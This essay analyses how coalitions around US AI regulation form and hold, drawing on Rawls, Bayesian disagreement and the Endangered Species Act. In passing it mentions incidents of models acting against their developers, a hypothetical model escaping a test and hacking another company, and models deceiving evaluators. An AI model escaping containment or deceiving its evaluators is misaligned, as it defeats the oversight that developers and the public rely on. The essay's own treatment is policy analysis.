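A poll that records only support or opposition cannot show why people support a policy. Suppose 80% of each party supports mandatory AI tests. Supporters might all fear biased decisions, in which case they agree on the reason as well as the rule. Some might fear for their jobs and others for their children, which would be an incompletely theorized agreement. Or half might expect the tests to stop AI while the other half expect them to clear it for use, which would be spurious unanimity.

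In a small-scale version of Rawls's overlapping consensus, voters would need moral grounds for the rule and would have to keep supporting it if their side gained power. Even a poll that recorded their reasons would not be enough to show this. Someone who wants tests only to protect their own job, for example, may no longer have a reason to support them after retiring.

The change of president in 2025 offers a little evidence on the second condition. Support for testing in the Maryland surveys was 81% in March 2024, under Biden, and 79% in the summer of 2025, under Trump. A large majority of Democrats still supported testing, even though most Democrats did not trust the government to regulate AI well. This suggests that their support did not depend on their party controlling the White House. But under the proposal in the survey question, an independent body could run the tests, so Democrats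 may not have imagined Trump's officials running them.

Pollsters could check whether support depends on which party is in charge by telling a random half of respondents that the other party would appoint the head of the testing agency, and comparing the two halves. They could also ask people who fear job losses whether they would still want tests if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed. Gallup's results suggest that having independent experts run the tests could make support less dependent on who wins elections, since 72% of Americans wanted such experts to test AI systems and only 48% wanted the government to do it.

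## Coalitions for AI regulation since 2023

Rawls's test of an overlapping consensus is whether groups keep supporting it after they gain or lose power. Polls can measure support for a rule, but whether that support lasts can only be seen when power actually shifts. Since 2023, American groups with different views of AI have formed several alliances, and the balance of power has shifted around some of them, though Rawls's test applies to these alliances only by analogy.

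### Baptists and bootleggers

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A week later the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that used an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain such alliances.

In 1983 Yandle wrote about laws in the American South that stopped shops from selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their lawful competitors could not sell that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers never had to explain their own reason for wanting them. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief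 executives who want regulation to keep out new competitors.

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. If every developer has to spend $20 million a year on compliance, the cost is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

Baptists and bootleggers who support the same law have an incompletely theorized agreement, but the bootleggers' support is only a modus vivendi. They would turn against the law if the police started using it to arrest them. Bootleggers are hard to recognize, because a company that supports a rule on principle and one that supports it for profit behave alike as long as the rule is profitable. The details of the rules a company proposes are better evidence of its motive than its support is, and so is its reaction to a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. A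 company may also have both motives, and then the test is whether it would support the rule for the moral reason alone.

### The split over SB 1047

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 does not fit Andreessen's account well, because most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill. So did many investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who feared a catastrophe; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, also supported it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have been an effective way to burden small start-ups.

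Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, and after the legislature made some of them, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it sorted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

After the veto, many of the bill's supporters turned to disclosure laws, and Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because these seemed to be all that was possible, and that such measures are "not enough". In December 2026 he described Anthropic's approach to both California bills as pragmatic, in that the company had wanted the strictest rules it thought could pass, according to a Chinese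 news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

The alliance for SB 1047 was neither a modus vivendi nor an overlapping consensus, because the bill never became law and nobody had to comply with it. The later settlement on disclosure was a modus vivendi with respect to its limits. Amodei's explanation suggests that Anthropic supported disclosure on principle but accepted those limits only because it and its allies were too weak to get more.

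### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors defended the powers of the states. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wanted to keep laws that protected consumers. Child-safety groups worried about chatbots, musicians about imitations of their voices, and AI safety groups about catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the moratorium and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

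Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, on a five-year version with exemptions. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, since he had already lost and had little to gain from opposing the amendment. Blackburn's objection was conditional, as she said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and for privacy.

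The 2025 alliance had agreed only on what to prevent, and it divided once Congress considered offering something in return. In their June 2026 draft, Trahan and Obernolte proposed federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other members might have accepted the exchange if the federal rules had been stronger.

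For senators such as Blackburn, the vote was therefore a modus vivendi, because they opposed a moratorium that offered them nothing and were open to a better bargain. Some Republicans may have had a firmer commitment to the powers of the states. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly objected in late 2025 when President Trump, a fellow Republican, planned to limit state AI laws by executive order. A few such objections do not make the whole alliance an overlapping consensus, and someone who wants states to be free to regulate AI may also hope they do not regulate it.

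### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

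The statement's introduction mentions dangers including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. A signatory could worry about any one of these and dismiss the rest.

This alliance comes closest of these to an overlapping consensus. Its best-known signatories had moral grounds of their own, and few stood to profit from a ban. Their politics differ so much that the statement is hard to see as a bargain over power.

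But the signatories' commitment is untested, since Congress has not come close to enacting the ban. A nationalist who came to power might decide that the United States needed to build superintelligence before China did. The signatories also agreed on an abstract principle and left its application open. Scientists would have to decide how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows, and politicians would have to decide whether a poll is enough to show public buy-in or a referendum is needed.

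### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from people inside AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the first to sign (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement now lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

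Some signatories' personal comments show how much their reasons differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in a deadly race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and that people must slow it down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thinks the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity depend on an effort with American support. Dawn Song of Meta refers to her research on AI agents that exploit software flaws. Laura Weidinger of Google reasons that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could accept this reason.

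The letter calls for the ability to slow down without specifying when to use it. Gao would presumably want to use it soon, while another signatory might hope never to need it. The signatories also differ about who should start. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to begin designing the tools before the government gets involved.

According to the letter, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did is not necessarily selfish, because even people who prefer to act justly may need assurance that others will too. A harder test of its motives would be whether it still wanted its own government to be able to slow it down when it had a decisive lead. The letter is therefore neither a modus vivendi nor an overlapping consensus on a slowdown. Many signatories probably own shares in their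 employers that could lose value in a slowdown, so their signing is some evidence that they were sincere.

### Company leaders and the charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the general direction. The companies' voluntary Accord with the White House followed on 29 September, but Congress passed no law.

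On 30 November the leaders of three companies spoke again, and this time their proposals were different:

- Amodei outlined legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or release.
- Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before they crossed each threshold.
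- Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

All of them think that companies should not set the pace alone, but their proposals would treat the same developer differently. A fixed wait would delay a company even if it had excellent safeguards, while Altman and Brockman would let it continue as soon as it had proved that its safeguards were adequate. None of these proposals is the ban that the signatories of the superintelligence statement want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

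David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies get the government to write rules that favour them. As VandeHei and Allen report, Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In Yandle's terms, he is casting the big laboratories as the bootleggers. But Amodei's outline is for frontier models, and a law with revenue thresholds like those in California and New York would exempt most makers of small ones. That exemption would answer Sacks's complaint, but safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

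Critics on the left make the same charge but support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Even before the November plan, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that outside monitors need the threat of government penalties to be effective. Amodei's later request for binding law partly meets the objection about penalties. Karpf thus shares Sacks's view of Amodei's incentives but not his opposition to government regulation.

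The waiting period is weak evidence of regulatory capture. If every developer had to wait 90 days after each new model, a company that was six months ahead would stay about six months ahead, so the rule would not obviously help or hurt Anthropic's position. Audits and legal work are more likely to favour a rich company, though mainly over rivals large enough for the law to cover.

Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed model releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. But Amodei explains in the November essay that responsible practices can benefit a company enough to offset their disadvantages. Job candidates choose Anthropic because of these practices, and other companies then copy them to compete. Voluntary restraint is therefore consistent with both principle and long-term self-interest.

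The leaders' alliance is best described as a modus vivendi among rivals, because each wants limits that also bind the others. Amodei writes that only law can ensure that everyone complies. The main evidence against this description is that the leaders repeated their request after two months without legislation, when they could have dropped it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, between Amodei's two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluators to assess frontier models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the developer if the fee did not depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,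 2026).

Safety advocates thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

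The draft made it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet thresholds like those in SB 53. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of allowing the release.

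The earlier testing example shows why that omission matters. After a flag, the sceptic thought the model had a 14% chance of being dangerous. Blocking it would give up an expected gain of 0.86 × 10 = 8.6 units and avoid an expected loss of 0.14 × 100 = 14 units. A judge who weighed only the harm of blocking would count the 8.6 and overlook the 14. In practice the government's lawyers would describe the danger, but in a close case the wording could decide the outcome.

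Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him explaining that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody puts their ideal law in such a draft, but thinks it shows what compromise a company would accept. In his December post, Amodei conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the text would have overridden too many state laws.

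Commercial interest is one explanation for the draft. Hashim also suggests that Anthropic, which the Trump administration had targeted, wanted to protect itself from officials. Requiring the government to go to court makes sense if Anthropic feared that the Commerce Secretary would use safety as a pretext. If that was the reason, Anthropic might accept a stronger agency under a president it trusted more. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research, which a company interested only in avoiding regulation would have had little reason to include.

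Anthropic and its critics shared reasons for their alliance, since both fear a catastrophe and want outside evaluators. They had agreed on a mid-level principle but not on how to apply it, and despite their shared reasons they split when somebody wrote down the details. The alliance was not a modus vivendi, because its members shared more than a convenient bargain, nor was it an overlapping consensus on the draft rules, because they disagreed about those rules.

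Political conditions had also changed what the advocates would accept. Hashim points out that the FRONTIER Act dates from early summer, when voters paid less attention to AI safety. After several incidents in which models acted against their developers' wishes, he expected stronger laws to be possible. Mowshowitz likewise says he would now reject the kind of compromise Anthropic seemed to accept, even on better terms.

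### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins on 3 November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats. The elections are a test of Rawls's question of whether an agreement lasts when the balance of power shifts, because the groups that wanted stricter rules now needed their opponents less.

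The industry's political spending failed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited money), began with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage regulation. By October it reported no new donations. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million in spending by funds on its side and $44.4 million by funds that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, one of the winning groups, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First's political arm, so a company paid for part of the moral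 advocates' campaign.

AI probably did not decide who won Congress. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same about other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim also thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The change in power was therefore partly unrelated to AI, which makes it a better test than an election fought mainly over AI.

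The winners have kept the measures they had agreed on and are asking for more. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers, but it drops the override of stronger state laws that had been part of her bargain with Obernolte. Schiff wants to require approval before release. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stricter bill than the original FRONTIER Act, and thinks strict liability or a pause on new data centres may become possible. The Democratic sponsors pass Rawls's test on audits, because they still support them after winning. The limits they had accepted were a modus vivendi, since they began to drop them once they could.

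The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, but four weeks after the elections he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Amodei's company had circulated a draft that overrode state laws, but in December he said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard. Both changes look like adjustments to a new balance of power, and Hashim predicted that companies would soften their opposition to avoid upsetting Congress.

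However, Altman had supported a slowdown in September, and Cimino had promised to revise the draft in October, both before anyone knew the election results. The Brockmans may also have supported Leading the Future because it sought a single federal law, which is compatible with wanting that law to limit superintelligence. Rawls's test concerns what a group would do if its power changed but its views did not. In 2026 both may have changed, since models had also become more capable and caused more incidents.

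Safety advocates now disagree about how to use their influence. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI's abilities and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Both groups can support audits, but the first may think a 90-day wait is far too short, while the second may see it as a useful precaution. Their populist allies are focused on data centres. Gage reports that voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. A law limiting construction might please those voters without requiring any safety tests.

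It is too early to tell whether the losing side will keep to what it has accepted. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were already divided before the elections over how far a bill should go. If Democrats hold 56 seats, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly, and Trump could veto any bill Congress passes.

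The companies' commitments are also untested. In his December post, Amodei said that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that contain his five elements, and that people would soon see it do so. A good test would be a bill that requires audits and a waiting period, leaves stronger state laws in force, and lets officials block one of Anthropic's models without first going to court.

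## How long agreement lasts when risk estimates change

Rawls's test asks whether a group would keep supporting an agreement if its power changed but its views did not. For AI policy, it also helps to ask whether each party would keep supporting a measure if its estimate of the risk changed and its power did not. Power in Congress usually shifts only at elections, but a new model or an accident can change people's estimates within days.

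In the earlier example, the light rule costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 100 if a new model is dangerous, while the strict rule costs 50 and averts 500. The alarmed party puts the chance of danger at 20% and the sceptic puts it at 2%, so both support the light rule. The table shows what each rule would be worth to the sceptic at other estimates. It includes a version of the light rule with an added benefit of 2 units unrelated to catastrophe, for example from incident reports that help businesses avoid unreliable products.

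| Sceptic's estimate | Light rule | Light rule with unrelated benefit | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +1 | −50 |
| 0.5% | −0.5 | +1.5 | −47.5 |
| 2% | +1 | +3 | −40 |
| 15% | +14 | +16 | +25 |

If the sceptic's estimate falls to 0.5%, they no longer consider the light rule worthwhile and stop supporting it. If the rule also provides the unrelated benefit, they would keep supporting it even if they became certain that the model was safe. If their estimate rises to 15%, they come to prefer the strict rule. The alarmed party already prefers it, so the two can agree on the strict rule instead.

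If the alarmed party's estimate fell to 5%, the light rule would still be worth 4 units to that party, but the strict rule would leave it 25 units worse off, so it would stop asking for the strict rule. Reassuring evidence can therefore strengthen agreement on the light rule or end it, depending on whose estimate falls and how far.

Support for a rule can survive a shift in power but not a change in risk estimates, or the reverse. A sceptic who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe might keep the light rule after winning an election but drop it after a year of reassuring results. A company that supports the rule only because it burdens smaller rivals would keep it however high or low the estimated risk, but might drop it if those rivals disappeared.

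Estimates of a rule's cost matter as much as estimates of the danger. Once a developer has set up a reporting system, running it might cost 0.3 units instead of 1. The rule would then be worth keeping at any risk estimate above 0.3%, so the sceptic would have no reason to repeal it even at an estimate of 0.5%. If the light rule turned out to cost 3 units instead, the sceptic would oppose it while still estimating the risk at 2%.

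### Why shared evidence may not bring people together

A classic argument that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1954 suggests that the parties' estimates should eventually converge as evidence accumulates. A person who revises their credences by Bayes' rule, and who starts by giving the truth a probability above zero, will eventually learn it if they see enough informative evidence. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

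*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this argument depends on people being completely certain how to interpret the evidence. Even slight doubt about that can leave them in permanent disagreement.

Suppose Carol and Dan want to know whether a method of training AI is dangerous, and researchers run the same test on thousands of models trained that way. At first, Carol thinks the probability that the method is dangerous is one third, and Dan thinks it is two thirds. Carol expects about 70% of the results to be alarming if the method is dangerous and about 30% if it is safe. Dan expects about 75% and 25%. Each also thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the results are unrelated to danger, in which case any percentage of alarming results is equally likely.

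The share of alarming results settles at 70%. Carol becomes almost certain that the method is dangerous. Dan expected 75% or 25%, and after thousands of runs he cannot attribute the difference to chance. He concludes that the test is uninformative and keeps his credence that the method is dangerous at two thirds. If the share had settled at 75%, Dan would have become almost certain of the danger and Carol would have stayed at one third. At 50%, both would have dismissed the test. With these starting points, their credences end up at least about a third apart whatever the results are, even as their doubts about the test shrink towards zero.

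If Dan had no doubt about the test, he would treat 70% as a strange run of luck, decide it was much closer to 75% than to 25%, and agree with Carol. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unappealing because it means people never question their assumptions, even when the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts them. In their example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. An AI test that flagged every model, including very simple ones, would lose credibility in the same way.

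After thousands of results, Carol and Dan both predict that about 70% of the next ones will be alarming, but they disagree about what this means. Similarly, an alarmed researcher and a sceptical one might agree on exactly how often models deceive their evaluators and still disagree about whether people are likely to lose control of AI.

The result depends on how people's doubts are distributed. If they consider large errors in their assumptions extremely improbable, as they would under a normal distribution, small doubts may lead to only small disagreements. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when doubts are small enough, people's beliefs become very close for long periods before they separate again. So if experts' estimates of AI risk converged for a few years, that would not show that the agreement would last.

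This seems to conflict with the theorem of Kartik and colleagues, in which each side expects evidence to bring the other closer, but that theorem assumes both sides agree on how accurate the test is, and people who disagree about AI often do not. The political scientist John Bullock concludes that voters who reason by Bayes' rule need not agree more as they learn more, and that continuing disagreement between partisans is therefore never clear evidence of bias. Similarly, continuing disagreement between people who are alarmed about AI and people who are not is not clear evidence of bad faith on either side.

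### An incident that each side reads differently

Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, and its developer repairs the fault within a week. The alarmed party thinks such an escape is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so its estimate that AI is dangerous rises from 20% to 43%. The sceptic thinks people find and repair faults quickly when a technology is under control, so the whole episode, including the quick repair, is only a third as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The sceptic's estimate falls from 2% to about 0.7%.

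Both parties have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same event, but the sceptic's risk estimate is now below the 1% needed to justify the light rule, while the alarmed party wants the strict rule more than before. The incident has ended their agreement, though many people would expect it to unite them.

Incidents can also move people in the same direction. The Hugging Face hack, for example, led OpenAI to ask for a stricter law, though this does not show that anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe changed.

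The parties could reduce the problem by writing down their predictions before the next incident. A sceptic who believes that developers fix such faults should expect few similar escapes in the following year, while the alarmed party should expect more, perhaps by different methods. The outcome would show whether repairs last. It might not settle how dangerous AI is, for the reason that divided Carol and Dan, but the written predictions would make it harder for either side to claim afterwards that it had expected the result.

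The parties to an agreement could also say in advance what would end their support. This would make the agreement less likely to break unexpectedly, which *Bridging the Gap* warns could happen. A sceptic could say, for example, that they would want to repeal a testing rule if three years of tests found nothing, and they wouldn't need to defend that condition philosophically.

### The Endangered Species Act

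In 1973 the US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously. According to E&E News, the Senate approved it twice without dissent, and the House passed it by 390 to 12 and, in its final form, by 355 to 4. No member of the House spoke against it. President Richard Nixon, a conservative Republican who had asked for stronger legislation, signed it on 28 December.

That August a zoologist named David Etnier had found an unfamiliar fish, about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. He called it the snail darter. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, was building the Tellico Dam downstream, which would turn that part of the river into a reservoir. In 1975 the Interior Department listed the fish as endangered, and opponents of the dam sued.

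The Supreme Court stopped the dam in June 1978 by six votes to three. The opinions in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill et al* (Burger, Powell and Rehnquist, 1978) show what the Act's supporters had left unsettled. Chief Justice Warren Burger, for the majority, held that Congress had intended to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". The Act required every federal agency to ensure that its actions did not jeopardize an endangered species, with no exception for a dam that was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million. Burger thought judges should not guess whether Congress would have decided differently if it had foreseen the case. Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, thought Congress could not have intended an absurd result, and wanted an interpretation with "some modicum of common sense".

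Burger had good evidence that the strictness was deliberate. A 1966 law had told agencies to preserve habitats only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their main purposes. Congress left such qualifications out of the final Act, and one of its sponsors, John Dingell, told the House that the Air Force would have to stop bombing practice that threatened whooping cranes. But Burger conceded that nobody in Congress had discussed a project close to completion. Pacific Legal Foundation, a law group that defends property owners, argues in *Is endangered species protection the highest government priority?* that members never imagined the Act would apply so broadly. Both accounts may be right, because legislators can choose strict words on purpose without foreseeing everything those words will require.

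The House committee's report on the Endangered Species Act said that plants and animals might hold cures for cancer, and that self-interest was reason enough for caution. Someone who voted for the Act on those grounds could reasonably doubt that saving one of about 130 known species of darter was worth stopping a dam, unlike someone who thought it wrong to let any species die out.

Since 1973, people had learned how much preventing extinction could cost, but not that extinction was any less likely or less serious than they had thought. Supporters of an AI law should therefore ask one another what cost, as well as what probability of harm, would make them withdraw their support. A comparable case for AI would be an official holding back a finished model after its developer has spent billions of dollars on it.

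Congress responded within months. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *History of the Endangered Species Act*, amendments in 1978 created a cabinet-level committee that could exempt projects, and required officials to consider economic effects when deciding which habitat to protect. The League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species Act* (1978) records that the House also voted 231 to 157 to exempt Tellico completely. The committee denied the dam an exemption. Congress then exempted it by separate legislation, and TVA finished the dam.

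The court had started from the premise that the dam would wipe out the known population of snail darters or destroy its essential habitat. By the early 1980s, biologists had found or established the fish in ten other places, and the government eventually declared it recovered. Its recovery did not restore agreement about the Act. Conflicts over the northern spotted owl and the delta smelt had already divided people along similar lines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act* notes that the law often becomes the visible focus of disputes that are really about scarce land and resources.

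The Endangered Species Act has lasted much longer than the agreement that produced it. In 1982 Congress made it stricter by requiring officials to decide which species to list without considering the economic effects, and more flexible by letting landowners obtain permits for accidental harm. In 2004 it exempted some military land from habitat protection. It has not reauthorized the Act's funding since 1992. But critics of a law also need to agree on what should replace it. Two attempts by Representative Richard Pombo to rewrite the Act failed, and in April 2026 House leaders postponed a vote on another overhaul after some Republicans objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Endangered Species Overhaul Vote Pulled After GOP Opposition* (2026). *Future unclear for House ESA overhaul* (Brugger, 2026) reports that the sceptics included Florida Republicans worried about offshore drilling.

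An AI law could survive for the same reason. A sceptic whose estimate fell to 0.5% would not vote for the light rule again, but repealing it would take a new majority. That requirement protects good and bad rules equally, and it makes people more cautious about passing a rule.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

*Bridging the Gap* cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted on 10 December 1948, as an achievement of incompletely theorized agreement. The usual illustration is a remark by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. V. Bradley Lewis recounts that when someone asked Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, he replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why."

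In 1947 and 1948 UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, asked intellectuals and political and religious leaders around the world for their views on human rights. The *Table of Contents for Letters to the Contrary*, a collection of the replies, describes a group of Catholic writers, including Maritain, who traced all rights and duties to a spiritual source and objected to a purely liberal or humanist basis. First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* says Maritain quickly saw that agreement on a common philosophy was impossible, but that people could still make progress on practical matters. Recent memories of the war helped them make that progress.

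Historians have since cast doubt on part of this story. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, concludes from archival research that the survey was much less than people supposed when they cited it as proof of a worldwide consensus. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* adds that UNESCO's effort to shape the Declaration failed. According to Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, Maritain influenced the thinking that led to the Declaration but did not take an active part in drafting it. His remark is therefore weak evidence of how governments came to agree on rights, though it describes well how people can do so.

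The governments did not all agree, either. Forty-eight of the UN's 58 members voted for the Declaration. Abhipedia lists eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

Governments continued to agree on the list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but not on which rights to prioritize or how to enforce them. The Declaration is still the starting point for later human rights agreements, and many national constitutions draw on it. But when governments turned it into binding law in 1966, they split it into one treaty on civil and political rights and another on economic and social rights, largely because of the Cold War.

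The Declaration's long life is weaker evidence than it may seem that agreement can last without shared reasons, because the Declaration was not legally binding. A government could endorse it without giving up anything comparable to a dam. An international statement on AI safety could last just as long if it required as little. The Endangered Species Act is the harder and more useful comparison for a law that lets officials block an AI model.

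### Triggers, reviews, sunsets and delegation

Legislators who expect risk estimates to change can write a law that changes with the estimates. Each common design for such a law lets legislators postpone a particular disagreement.

| Design | Disagreement it postpones | If the parties still disagree later |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tied to a test result | How likely the danger is | They argue about whether the result counts |
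| Review date | What the evidence will show | The rule stays as it is |
| Sunset clause | Whether the rule should be permanent | The rule ends |
| Delegation to an agency | How the rule applies to hard cases | Whoever controls the agency decides |

Both parties can benefit if legislators adopt the light rule with a trigger that replaces it with the strict rule if a test flags the model. With the test from the earlier example, a flag raises the alarmed party's estimate to 67% and the sceptic's to 14%, high enough for both to prefer the strict rule. Before the test, the alarmed party expects to gain about 71 units from the trigger, compared with 50 from adopting the strict rule immediately. The sceptic expects to gain about 1.8, compared with 1 from the light rule alone.

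The sceptic's support depends heavily on how accurate they think the test is. If they came to think it flagged 15% of safe models instead of 10%, their risk estimate after a flag would be 9.8%, and the strict rule would no longer be worthwhile. After an unexpected number of flags, the sceptic might also conclude, like Dan, that the test is uninformative. A law can make it harder to act on such changes of mind by specifying the test, the result that counts and who decides.

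The Endangered Species Act worked much like a trigger. Once officials had listed the snail darter and identified its critical habitat, the Tennessee Valley Authority automatically had a duty not to destroy that habitat, and the Supreme Court enforced the duty despite the expense. Congress then exempted the Tellico Dam. A later legislature that dislikes the result can override a trigger, even one that binds agencies, courts and companies.

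A review date only commits the parties to looking at the evidence again, so it is easier to accept than a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. But a review may change nothing. If Congress reviewed a testing rule after three years and could not agree on a new version, the old rule would continue. People who like the existing rule should therefore prefer a review, and people who dislike it should prefer a sunset clause.

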